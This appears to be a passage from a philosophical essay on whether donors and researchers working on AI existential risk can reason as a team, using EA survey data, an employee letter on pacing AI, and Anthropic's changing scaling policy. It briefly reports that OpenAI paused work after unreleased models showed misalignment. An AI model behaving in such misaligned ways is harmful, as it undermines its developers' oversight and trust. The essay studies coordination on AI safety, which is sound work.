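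The rewards are also far more certain in the laboratory, where two people who both cooperate in the stag hunt are sure to get their 200 yen. Even together, donors may have only a small chance of preventing a catastrophe, and if none happens, they will probably never know whether they made a difference. The joint gain that Bacharach thought brings "we" to mind is also easier to notice when it is money the players will receive within the hour.

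## Whether donors and researchers on AI and existential risk identify as one group

In laboratory games, the experimenter tells players who else is in their group. People who fund or do work on existential risk have to decide this for themselves, and they could plausibly choose any group, from the colleagues in one office to everyone alive.

### The people and the money

The donors are staff at large foundations and individuals like Shivani, and the researchers work in AI companies, non-profits, universities and government institutes. Those who work on AI safety are the easiest to count. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that they fill the equivalent of 1,100 full-time jobs, about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400.

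The author listed about 120 organisations and guessed the size of each from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. A reader noticed that the new figures for earlier years were consistently higher than the old ones, and suggested that the true total might now be 50 to 100 per cent above the estimate. The author replied that a simpler model and a longer list of organisations explained much of the revision, but accepted that the method misses people who work on safety only some of the time. The estimate is also a year old, and at the growth rates in the analysis, 21 per cent a year for technical staff and about 30 per cent for the rest, the total would now be nearly 1,400, which is still small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

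Donors are harder to count, since anyone can give without joining anything. Dietz (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, looked at one effective altruist organisation, Giving What We Can, whose members had by then given about $25 million to charities of all kinds. If they had spent it all on AI safety, then by Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures they would together have had a 1 in 4 million chance of preventing a catastrophe.

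The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provides the majority of funding under the banner of effective altruism, according to *Doing good together: how to coordinate effectively and avoid single-player thinking* by 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity. (The foundation is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours.) Bacharach's assumption that ω is the same for every member fits this community badly. If a project needs half of the community's money, it can't go ahead without the foundation, however many small donors identify with the group.

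Not everyone who works on AI safety belongs to the effective altruism movement. The count of 1,100 includes about 50 people at the European AI Office and 75 at Britain's AI Security Institute, many of whom may have no connection with the movement. Surveys of effective altruists therefore cover only part of the population and leave out many of the people a donor would most want to know about.

### The effective altruism label

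Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs a regular survey of effective altruists. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024) invited anyone who felt they "broadly identify with effective altruism" or was engaged with the community, however loosely. People who had no interest in the movement had no reason to take part, so the survey can't measure what share of all donors identify with it. It's also unclear what respondents mean by "identify". Many may only agree with the movement's ideas or like its members.

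How people behaved after a crisis is better evidence of group identification. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors, of fraud. When Rethink Priorities surveyed the community that December, around half of respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organisations, their leaders, and the community and its norms.

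Moss, Elsey and Sleegers surveyed 398 people a year later, between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, for *Updates on community health survey results* (2024). Thirty-one per cent had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, and 15 per cent had stopped promoting effective altruism for a while. Only 4.3 per cent had stopped working on its projects altogether, and 2.5 per cent had stopped donating. But people who had left the movement were unlikely to answer, so the true figures are probably higher.

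People can drop the label and still identify with the group in the sense that matters for team reasoning. A researcher may avoid the term in public because she thinks it would harm a joint project, and a team member could have that reason. A reply from the survey team suggests that some people were acting strategically in this way. But if Hindriks is right that people trust each other when they know they share a category, avoiding the label may reduce trust, because two researchers who both avoid it may never discover that they share the category.

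The small number of donors who stopped giving is also hard to interpret. On Sugden's account, a donor who loses confidence in the others should stop. Those who kept giving may have lost faith in leaders but not in one another, or they may never have relied on other donors because each thought her own gift did enough good by itself.

### Whether trust has recovered

Satisfaction with the community fell slightly after the FTX collapse. *EA Survey 2022* reports average ratings of 7.26 out of 10 in 2020 and 6.95 among people who answered after the collapse. In the survey of 398 people a year later, the average was 6.77.

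The later respondents nevertheless remembered being even less satisfied just after the collapse. On average, people whose answers the researchers could match across the two surveys recalled their satisfaction as 6.9, but they had reported 7.4 at the time. Moss and colleagues think satisfaction may have kept falling as details of the scandal came out, then recovered a little before the second survey.

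The researchers measured trust in three organisations separately from satisfaction. Most respondents trusted 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups. But trust in Open Philanthropy and the Centre had fallen since December 2022, and the Centre was the least trusted of the three by a wide margin. Some 41 per cent of respondents agreed that the movement had a "vacuum of leadership", while 22 per cent disagreed. In a reply, the survey team warned that this question may have led people towards agreeing.

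The Centre for Effective Altruism reports that engagement with its programmes rose by 20 to 25 per cent in the first year of its strategy for 2025 and 2026, after moderate falls in 2023 and 2024. The Centre is reporting on its own performance, and engagement can grow without anyone regaining lost trust, since people who joined in 2025 may never have had an opinion about FTX. The surveys show that trust hadn't returned to its earlier level by January 2024, and the growth figures don't establish that it has since.

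Team reasoning depends more on confidence in other members than on trust in institutions. A donor could distrust every central organisation and still believe that thousands of people see the problem as she does. But institutions matter when several plans are equally good and somebody has to pick one.

### Shared priorities

Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, summarises the views of about 1,850 respondents to the 2024 survey. The risks of AI and global health and poverty were each rated a top or near-top priority by around 70 per cent of respondents, followed by biosecurity at 62 per cent. Asked how to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave an average of 35 per cent to the long-term future, 36.6 per cent to helping people in the near term and 24.3 per cent to helping animals in the near term. Highly engaged respondents gave more to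 the long-term future (38.9 per cent) and to animals (26.1 per cent), and less to people in the near term (29.6 per cent).

An average like this could come from people who share a plan to spend roughly a third on each cause. It could also come from a group in which a third want to spend everything on the long-term future, another third everything on poverty, and the rest everything on animals, so that nobody wants the average. The actual group falls somewhere between these two cases. Opinion was especially divided on animal welfare, which many people rated a top priority and others rated much lower.

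People who work on different causes may still have the same aim, since the first gifts to a cause usually do more good than later ones. 80,000 Hours suggests that even if everyone agreed about priorities, the community should put only about 40 per cent of its resources into the most effective area. It would put 23 per cent into the next one or two, 12 per cent into research on priorities, 15 per cent into neglected areas that might become important, and 10 per cent into areas with a high chance of success. These are rough guesses, but under a split like this a malaria researcher and an AI researcher could both be following the same plan.

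But some of the disagreement seems to concern the objective. People who endorsed longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future matter a great deal morally, were more likely to prioritise AI, and people who believed insects are sentient were more likely to prioritise animal welfare. Evidence could in principle settle whether insects are sentient. But how much weight to give people who don't exist yet is at least partly a question about what the team objective U should be, which evidence about AI wouldn't settle.

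Respondents who favoured interventions with a low probability of success and a high impact were also more likely to prioritise AI. This is a problem for the hope that team reasoning will bring in new donors. The people most concerned about AI already tend to give full weight to a 1 in 10 billion chance, so they don't need to consider the group's chance of success to see a reason to donate. People who ignore tiny probabilities have more need to consider the group's chance, but they seem less likely to think of AI as their cause.

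### Building frontier AI or stopping it

People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe disagree most sharply over whether anyone should be building the most capable systems. The count of 1,100 includes safety researchers at companies that build them (about 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI). It also includes 20 people at Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to building such systems, and 10 at ControlAI, another campaign group.

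A common defence of working for such a company is that somebody will build the technology anyway, so it is better for careful people to be among the first. Suppose Nadia, a researcher who believes this, thinks her company's presence lowers the risk of catastrophe from 6 to 5 per cent. Erik, a campaigner, thinks it speeds up a race between companies and raises the risk from 5 to 6 per cent. If each ranks outcomes only by humanity's chance of survival, they have the same objective and disagree about the means. Either would change sides if the other turned out to be right about the facts.

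But suppose Nadia accepts Erik's figures and still wants to build, because she thinks AI will cure diseases and that people alive today shouldn't have to wait. Then her objective differs from his. So does that of a colleague who would accept a slightly higher risk to see the company beat its competitors. Many people probably have a mixture of these motives, and some might not know what they would do if they changed their minds about the facts. We shouldn't infer that everyone involved shares an objective just because they all talk about safety.

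If Nadia and Erik share an objective, they could identify with the same group, but they couldn't yet use the schema to decide what to do. It requires common reason to believe that one plan is best, which they lack. Their efforts may also cancel out, because if one of them is helping, the other may be doing harm. Adding Nadia's chance of preventing a catastrophe to Erik's would therefore overstate what they can achieve together.

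In disagreements of this sort, 80,000 Hours recommends that people considering a risky action go by the median view in the community. If each member acts on her own judgment, the least cautious member decides for everyone. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an example from Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, in which a group of scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

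Nadia's company would have to accept this rule even if it thought the median view was mistaken. For example, it would not train a new system that the rest of the field thought too dangerous. People who identified with the whole field would probably accept a rule like this, since it settles a dispute over means without requiring anyone to change her mind. Someone who accepts it only when she agrees with the median view is still deciding as an individual.

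### The advice to think as a community

The rule is part of 80,000 Hours' broader attempt to get people to think in terms of "we". The organization calls the usual approach "single-player" thinking, in which a person assumes everyone else's actions are fixed and looks for the best thing she can add. It thinks this works when other people don't respond to what she does, but often leads to mistakes in a community whose members share her aims.

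Its alternative, the "portfolio approach", starts by viewing the community "more like a single entity maximising its impact". A person first lists the best opportunities open to the community as a whole, then works out the ideal way to distribute people among them, and only then asks what she can do to move the community towards this distribution.

In one example, a person is good at software engineering and average at non-profit operations. If she were the only one choosing, she should become an engineer and donate her earnings. But another member of the community is choosing between the same operations job and a career in finance, where he could earn and donate more than she could. The community does best if he goes into finance and she takes the operations job, even though engineering suits her better.

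This order of questions is much like team reasoning, but some of the advice requires only careful individual reasoning. Suppose Amy can take a job worth 10 or another worth 5. If she turns down the better job, Bob will certainly take it. If she takes it, he will do other work worth 8. In a single-player calculation, Amy gets no credit for taking the better job, because Bob would have done it anyway, so she takes the other one and the total is 15. If she takes the better job instead, Bob does his other work and the total is 18. Amy can see this without identifying with Bob, by predicting what he will do in each case, as Greaves would advise.

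Dividing the credit for a joint result does not make the contributors one agent either. David Manheim (2023), in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, recommends dividing it by the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over all the orders in which they could have joined. Readers of his post worked through a case in which three teams could each try to develop a vaccine. Every team has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, a vaccine is worth 8, and each attempt costs 2. The net expected value is 2 if one or two teams try, but only 1 if all three do. With all three as candidates, each team's Shapley value is one third, so a team that tried whenever its Shapley value was positive would go ahead. If the teams instead asked "What should we do?", they would see that at least one of them should stay out.

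80,000 Hours is too optimistic that shared aims will lead people to cooperate. It claims that two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma should definitely cooperate if each values the other's welfare. Gold and Sugden's two altruists are a counterexample, because each should defect if she thinks the other is likely to defect.

The advice draws attention to what members could gain together, which is the kind of cue Bacharach thought makes people think as "we". It also gives readers a reason to think this way, since the community will have more impact if they do. Bacharach and Sugden wouldn't accept this as a reason to identify with a group, though their objection is weaker for readers with an impartial aim. The advice may have little effect, however. Thom and colleagues failed to make students think as "we" with a pronoun-counting task. A long guide with arguments differs from that task, but its readers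 may agree with every argument and still decide as individuals.

Manheim thinks effective altruists already view their movement partly as a single actor, despite its incoherence. They share credit and avoid duplicating each other's work. He finds them much less cooperative with outsiders. Some, for example, speak of "non-EA money" and would rather have someone else pay for a project so that they can spend their own funds elsewhere. In team-reasoning terms, they include other effective altruists in the unit of agency and treat everyone else as part of the circumstances. Manheim objects that most of the world broadly shares their goals, if not their priorities.

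### Three candidates for "we"

A contributor could identify with everyone who works on the problem, with a smaller group, or with humanity. We can compare these groups' chances of preventing a catastrophe by assuming that each full-time job in AI safety costs $200,000 a year and achieves as much as Greaves and MacAskill cautiously estimate that sum would. The 1,100 jobs would then cost $1.1 billion over five years.

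| | What holds best | What is most in doubt | Chance if everyone takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The AI safety field** | Most members want to prevent a catastrophe | Whether they identify with the whole field and agree on a plan | 1 in 91,000 |
| **A team of 40 people** | They know one another and have a joint plan | Whether their objective is humanity's survival | 1 in 2.5 million |
| **Humanity** | Everyone is a member, and nearly everyone would prefer to survive | Whether people identify, and what the best plan is | 1 in 1,000 |

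If the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, all three chances are fifty times higher. These chances are only illustrations, since a researcher may achieve far more or far less than her salary would buy elsewhere, depending on how good she is.

#### The whole field

Philosophers disagree about whether a loose community can be an agent. In *Beyond Individualism*, Collins counts a group as an agent only if it has a decision-making procedure distinct from its members' own, such as a vote. Companies and states have one. The people who want to help others as much as possible do not, so Collins doesn't count them as a collective agent, and the same goes for everyone who works on AI safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism wants to take more responsibility for steering and coordinating effective altruism, but says that this "is not ownership" and that it doesn't want to be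 the only leader.

Dietz, more generously, argues that the effective altruism community may be organised enough to have obligations of its own, because its members broadly agree on values, work together and meet at conferences. He thinks that in cases like Henry's the group ought to produce the best outcome, even though each individual ought to do the most good she can on her own.

Neither view settles whether anyone identifies with the group. Two strangers in Hi-Lo can reason as a pair without a decision procedure, and a group might have an obligation that none of its members has thought about. Collins's requirement matters in practice because the field has many possible plans and its members disagree about them. Without a vote or a leader, they have no obvious way to reach the single best plan that the schema requires.

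The field's chance of 1 in 91,000 is only slightly above 1 in 144,768, Condorcet's threshold for counting a chance. If the members who reason as a team make up less than about 63 per cent of the field, their own chance falls below that threshold. The surveys give no reason to think that their share is 63 per cent or more. If the risk were 5 per cent, however, less than 2 per cent of the field would be enough.

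#### Smaller circles

80,000 Hours imagines each person at the centre of a set of rings, with close colleagues and friends near the middle and the world economy at the edge. Groups in the inner rings satisfy the premises of team reasoning more easily. For example, the members of a 40-person safety team know who belongs, have a manager who can choose between equally good plans, and can ask one another what they are trying to achieve.

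Researchers who identify with a group may still pursue the wrong objective. A researcher who identifies with her safety team may share an objective with a donor to AI safety, but if she identifies with the company that employs the team, she may come to treat its commercial success as part of U. The company has an incentive to encourage the favouritism towards one's own group that Dawes and his colleagues found, which can be bad for people outside the company.

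On the cautious figures, the 40 people also have a chance of only 1 in 2.5 million, which Condorcet would ignore. Circles with more money can have a higher chance. If a dozen people at a foundation decide how to spend $1 billion on AI safety, their joint chance is 1 in 100,000, nearly as high as that of the whole field. A discounter on their committee could meet Condorcet's threshold without identifying with anyone outside it, but Shivani can't join that committee.

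A state is a larger group that does have a procedure for making decisions, and it can regulate AI. Collins argues that citizens have duties to help their state do what it ought to do, even if a single vote or protest will almost certainly change nothing. She compares a citizen to Huckleberry Finn's respect for his friend Jim, who is a slave. That respect is to Huck's credit even when he acts against it, and likewise a citizen who does her part is a good feature of her state even when the state does wrong. A discounter could accept this reason to campaign for regulation without considering any probability. But this reason depends on what the state owes to particular people, and Collins doesn't extend it to loose groups of donors.

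#### Humanity

Humanity has the best chance if everyone takes part, because people could eliminate the risk from AI by not building dangerous systems. On cautious estimates, this would remove a 1 in 1,000 risk, which is large enough that even Buffon would not ignore it. The objective also seems simple, since hardly anyone wants humanity to die out.

This agreement is weaker than it looks. According to 80,000 Hours, most people alive today would rather focus on short-term issues than on distant generations. They may want humanity to survive but not want to give up much for a small reduction in the risk. Philosophers also disagree about whether a group as disorganised as humanity can have obligations, a dispute that Dietz describes and leaves open. Probably few people consider what all eight billion of us should do before they decide how to spend their money.

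The plan also depends on a few people who may not join in. Suppose ten companies could build a dangerous system, and the leaders of each are 50 per cent likely, independently, to follow humanity's best plan. All ten would follow it about one time in a thousand, which reduces the chance of preventing a catastrophe this way from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in a million. Even if Shivani identified completely with humanity, that figure would not change. Her part in the plan is to avoid building dangerous AI, which she never intended to build, so she still has to decide where to donate her $10,000.

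## Whether these donors and researchers can count on one another

Suppose Shivani thinks of herself as part of a smaller group, the people who give to AI safety. Most of them are strangers to her, so she has to judge from their public promises and past actions whether they will do their part. Strict assurance would have to cover every member, while the weakened version requires only that enough of them will probably take part.

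### What a giving pledge lets other donors expect

Many donors in and around effective altruism have taken the 10% Pledge, a lifetime commitment to give at least a tenth of their income to highly effective charities. Giving What We Can, which runs the pledge, announced its 10,000th pledger in *August News* (2025). About 1,100 people joined in 2025, and the organisation hopes for roughly 1,500 more in 2026 (*GWWC's 2026 strategy*, 2026).

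It is much less clear how many keep the pledge. Giving What We Can's *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* found that only about 30 per cent of pledgers were still recording donations on its platform five years after they started. If the rate was steady, about 21 per cent of those still recording stopped each year. But pledgers don't have to record their donations, so some of the other 70 per cent may still be giving. The *2025 Impact evaluation* reports that people drop out faster than Giving What We Can had estimated. Those who stay give more over time, and those who began with a trial pledge are much more likely to stay.

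The unrecorded donors could decide whether a joint project succeeds. If the research centre that needs gifts from 60 of 100 donors depends on pledgers five years from now, it has practically no chance if only the 30 per cent who record donations are still giving. If another 40 per cent are giving without recording it, the centre will almost certainly open. A donor can't tell from the published figure which situation she is in.

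She also can't tell where the money will go. Giving What We Can estimates that the average new pledger will give about $100,000 over a lifetime, so 10,000 pledgers would give $1 billion. On the cautious figures for AI safety, they would have to spend at least 69 per cent of it there to pass Condorcet's threshold. But Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) describes a community whose donors support causes from global health and animal welfare to climate and AI safety, and a pledger who gives only to malaria nets still keeps the pledge.

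The organisation attributes only about $15,000 of each new pledger's $100,000 to its own work, after discounting giving that it considers less effective or likely to have happened anyway. That figure matters for judging the organisation but not for assurance, because Shivani can rely on a pledger just as well if his pledge only shows what he was already going to do.

A pledger promises to give whether or not anyone else does, so the promise isn't evidence that he sees his gift as part of a joint plan, and it falls well short of strict assurance. It could support the weakened version for a project that any charitable donor would back, but Shivani would need to know how many pledgers are still giving and how many of those would choose AI safety.

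### What signing "Pacing the Frontier" shows

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI systems might soon speed up AI research beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace. Fortune (2026) called it unusual for employees of such fierce competitors to sign together.

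A copy of the list made that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. A few days later, the software developer Simon Willison gave the total as 1,324.

Most of the signers probably don't specialise in safety. More than 1,000 people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while the 2025 estimate of the AI safety field counted about 85 safety researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One signer leads Anthropic's pretraining, the stage that produces its base models. A safety researcher therefore learned that many colleagues who build these systems share her concern about the pace.

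The signers are still a small minority of the staff. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes a calculation, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. He adds that prominent people signed at a much higher rate. Employees who didn't sign may have agreed with the letter, disagreed with it or never read it.

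#### Common knowledge of a concern

Two signers hoped the letter would create common knowledge. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it helps to establish common knowledge of a possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at different companies, in both China and the US, see that the others also want to slow down.

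The public list is well suited to this. Like the graduates who declare their commitment at a meeting, each signer can see the other names and has reason to believe that the others can see hers. But the signatures give them common reason to believe only that the signers want a way to slow AI development together in case it becomes necessary. As thezvi points out, they didn't ask anyone to slow down now.

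Their comments show how much they disagree beyond that. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet, while David Clyde of OpenAI fears every future he can foresee without a negotiated slowdown soon. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks trying to control the pace could do more harm than good, but would rather have a planned attempt than a panicked one. Lauren Deason of Meta wants much more clarity about what "pacing" means. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concluded that the signers don't agree with each other.

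Vague wording made some of this disagreement possible. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, complained that "address emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or machines that wipe out humanity. In thezvi's view, the ambiguity is deliberate and justified because it let more people sign. Vague wording is a good way to show the government broad support, but the signers learn less about one another. If Nadia signs because she fears extinction, she can't assume that the next signer has the same goal.

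#### Readiness to act

A signature is even weaker evidence of readiness to act. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, even a selfish player who intends to defect would like someone to make both players cooperate. An employee who will keep racing until a government stops everyone could therefore sign the letter sincerely.

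Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic commented, "We can't do this unless everyone does." One of Sugden's team reasoners might say this while waiting for assurance, but so might an altruist who thinks slowing down alone would be useless, or a competitor who doesn't want to lose ground.

Most people also risked fairly little by signing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so their employees had less reason to fear that signing would harm their careers. The anonymous signers took even less risk, and their colleagues can't ask them to do anything further without knowing who they are.

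The letter doesn't meet the strict standard, because the signers didn't commit to any joint action. Under the weakened standard, it is good evidence that many employees would support a government effort to build such tools, but poor evidence that they would, for example, refuse to work on a training run. If a refusal needed a quarter of Anthropic's staff, the signers there would be far too few even if they all joined. If it needed only a few people with essential skills, the senior signers would matter much more than the total number.

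### Company promises that depend on competitors

A researcher can't slow a company's work on her own, so what she can expect from colleagues elsewhere depends partly on their employers. Anthropic has tried to specify what it will do if its competitors act responsibly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now recommends stronger safeguards for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

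Anthropic still promises to delay development under certain conditions. These mainly concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as AI and weapons development:

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| **It has a significant lead, and no competitor will soon have such a model** | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has the lead |
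| **Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained** | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| **A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promise to match safe competitors resembles Sugden's requirement of assurance and is similarly strict. If four competitors each have an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting the condition, the chance that all four meet it is only 41 per cent. Anthropic also needs strong evidence that they have all met it, and it expects that it often won't have enough information to tell.

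Gold and Sugden compared mutually assured team reasoning to a treaty that takes effect once enough nations have committed themselves. Anthropic's promise instead takes effect once its competitors are already safe. Suppose only two companies are building such models, and both adopt this policy. If neither has strong safeguards or a clear lead, both can carry on without delay and still keep their promises. If both have strong safeguards, each has to keep up with the other. As in Hi-Lo, both outcomes are stable, and the policy itself doesn't move the companies from the worse one to the better one.

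#### A condition that readers missed

The earlier policy also depended on competitors, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The policy's first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. A later version allowed this if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others didn't follow, but since the 2026 change it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

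The policy's default matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. In that case, the new policy leaves the weaker safeguards in place, whereas the old one left the strong ones. A researcher at another company can therefore infer less about Anthropic's future behaviour than before, even though the old policy also had an escape clause.

Many people hadn't noticed the way out. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. Its readers still disagreed about whether earlier promises to delay "if needed" had depended on other companies. This confusion prevents assurance in Sugden's sense, because people who read the same promise differently don't have common reason to believe that anyone will keep it.

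Williams and Freund report that the change lost Anthropic some trust, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they prefer an honest statement of Anthropic's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. This is a good argument for the new policy, since false assurance could lead a researcher to rely on a pause that never comes. They also note that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress.

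Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise*). Five months later, he signed "Pacing the Frontier". Both acts are consistent with a willingness to slow down if others did, but a competitor who expected never to face that choice could also have done both.

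#### What the companies did next

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks pausing is appropriate, which doesn't help anyone predict whether it will. Later that month, it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

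In August, OpenAI paused some of its work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic replied that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. The two companies had no joint plan, so Anthropic didn't break a promise, but its reply gave no support to researchers who hoped that one company's pause would lead the other to pause.

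The companies came closer to reciprocity in September, when Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company and OpenAI pledged to match it. Anthropic went first, without waiting for evidence about its competitors, and so gave OpenAI a definite commitment to copy. OpenAI had already argued in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that independent evaluations provide additional evidence for claims about what models can do and how well safeguards work.

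Embedded evaluators could provide some of the evidence that Anthropic's promise to match safe competitors requires. They would also give Nadia a better source than a rival's own description of its safeguards. Both depend on how much the evaluators may see and whether they may report it. A company can also welcome inspection without agreeing to slow down, and the exchange involves only two companies. It gives reason to expect more openness at those two, which is useful under the weakened standard, but not to expect researchers throughout the industry to act together.

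### Grant records and joint funds

Donors leave a different kind of evidence when they publish their grants. Suppose ten donors have each paid a share of the same project's costs in each of the past five years. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a chance from a short record by adding one success and one failure to it, gives each donor a 6 in 7 chance of paying again, or about 86 per cent. If they decide independently, there is only a 21 per cent chance that all ten will pay, but a 96 per cent chance that at least seven will. A record like this can easily satisfy the weakened version of assurance but not the strict version.

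Shivani can also learn a good deal from records about whether donors will renew support for an existing research group, but much less about whether they would support a new one. One regular donor may want to prevent extinction, while another may like the group's director or forget to cancel the payment. If the project needs something different from them next year, these donors may no longer act alike.

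A large funder's record can also mislead. If a foundation provides 80 per cent of a project's money, five successful years may be little evidence of how reliable the smaller donors are. They may have given only because the foundation's support made success likely, and they may all leave at once if it does. Treating the donors as independent would then make their future support look far more secure than it is.

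Joint grant-making, such as that of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, deals with some of these problems. People who consider applications together can learn what the others value and agree on who will fund which project. If they have also pooled their money, nobody has to worry that the others will keep theirs. A small circle like this could come close to strict assurance. An outsider sees mainly which grants the circle made. She can predict that it will fund similar work again, but she has less evidence of how its members reason or whether they think of her as part of the group.

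### When each donor waits for the other

A good record can also give other donors a reason to hold back. In the giver's dilemma, donors who expect somebody else to fill a funding gap may each prefer to save their money for a project that the others care about less.

Suppose a safety research group needs one more gift of $100,000, and two donors have $100,000 each. Both value the group's work at 10. Each also has a favourite project, which she values at 6 and the other donor values at 2. A second gift to the research group would achieve nothing:

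| | Donor 2: research group | Donor 2: own favourite |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor 1: research group** | 10, 10 | 12, 16 |
| **Donor 1: own favourite** | 16, 12 | 8, 8 |

Each donor would like the other to pay for the research group. If Donor 1 thinks Donor 2 will pay with probability p, she expects 12 − 2p from funding the group and 8 + 8p from funding her favourite, so she should fund her favourite if p is more than 40 per cent. If each thinks the other is 50 per cent likely to pay, both fund their favourites, the group gets nothing, and each ends up with 8, the worst result in the table.

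Now suppose Donor 2 has filled the gap in each of the last five years. By Laplace's rule, Donor 1 should think Donor 2 is 86 per cent likely to fill it again, so Donor 1 will keep her own money for her favourite. Donor 2's reliability assures the research group of its funding, but it also means she pays every time. If she gets tired of this and waits for once, neither donor pays.

Talking helps less here than it did when two donors wanted the same thing and could settle the matter by one saying "I'll take A". Donor 1 does best if she can convincingly announce that she won't fund the research group, because Donor 2 then gets 12 by funding it and only 8 by refusing. But Donor 2 can make the same announcement, and if both stick to it, they are back to getting 8 each.

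They could instead split the cost. Suppose money does good in proportion to the amount given until the gap is filled, and each donor gives $50,000 to the group and $50,000 to her favourite. Each then gets 10 from the group, 3 from her own favourite and 1 from the other donor's, a total of 14. If one donor pays half, the other can't do better than to pay half too. The average payoff is also 14 when one donor covers the whole gap, so a team that maximises the average has no reason to prefer splitting. Sugden's emphasis on mutual advantage gives the donors a better reason to split, since both pay and both gain equally.

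The dilemma depends on the donors disagreeing about the value of their favourite projects. If both judged outcomes by the average, covering the gap would be worth 14 to each of them whoever paid, and they would only have to decide who should. The surveys of effective altruists suggest that donors who all want to prevent extinction may still disagree about which projects do so best, so they can end up waiting for one another.

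A small donor faces a similar problem when a foundation is likely to fill a group's funding gap. If Shivani gives $10,000 to a group that the foundation would otherwise have funded in full, she frees $10,000 of the foundation's money for something else. Her gift isn't wasted, but its effect depends on how the foundation uses that money. To know what she is contributing to, she needs to know the foundation's funding policy as well as its past grants.

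### Pledges that bind only when enough people sign

Donors can avoid much of this waiting with a conditional pledge. Suppose a research centre needs $600,000, and 100 donors could each give $10,000. Each might sign a public statement: "As my part in opening this centre together, I will pay $10,000 if at least 60 of us have signed by 1 December." If fewer than 60 sign, nobody pays.

This provides much of what Sugden's premises require. The statement specifies the group's objective and each person's part in the plan. A donor who signs sincerely shows that she sees her payment as part of a joint action and will do her part if enough others do. Because the list is public, each signer has reason to believe this about the others, and to believe that they believe it about her. As with the treaty, no signer has to act before the others.

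A conditional pledge also makes strict assurance more realistic in a large group. Shivani needs no confidence in the donors who didn't sign, because the team can consist of the signers alone. If 90 donors sign, however, they will raise $300,000 more than the centre needs. They could avoid this, and settle who should pay, by agreeing in advance to divide the cost equally, so that 90 signers would pay about $6,667 each.

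Browne would point out that a donor could sign such a pledge without any team reasoning. A donor who thinks the centre is worth more than her share of the cost can see that signing might help to open it, and that she pays nothing if the appeal fails. For most donors this is an advantage, because the centre opens however they reason.

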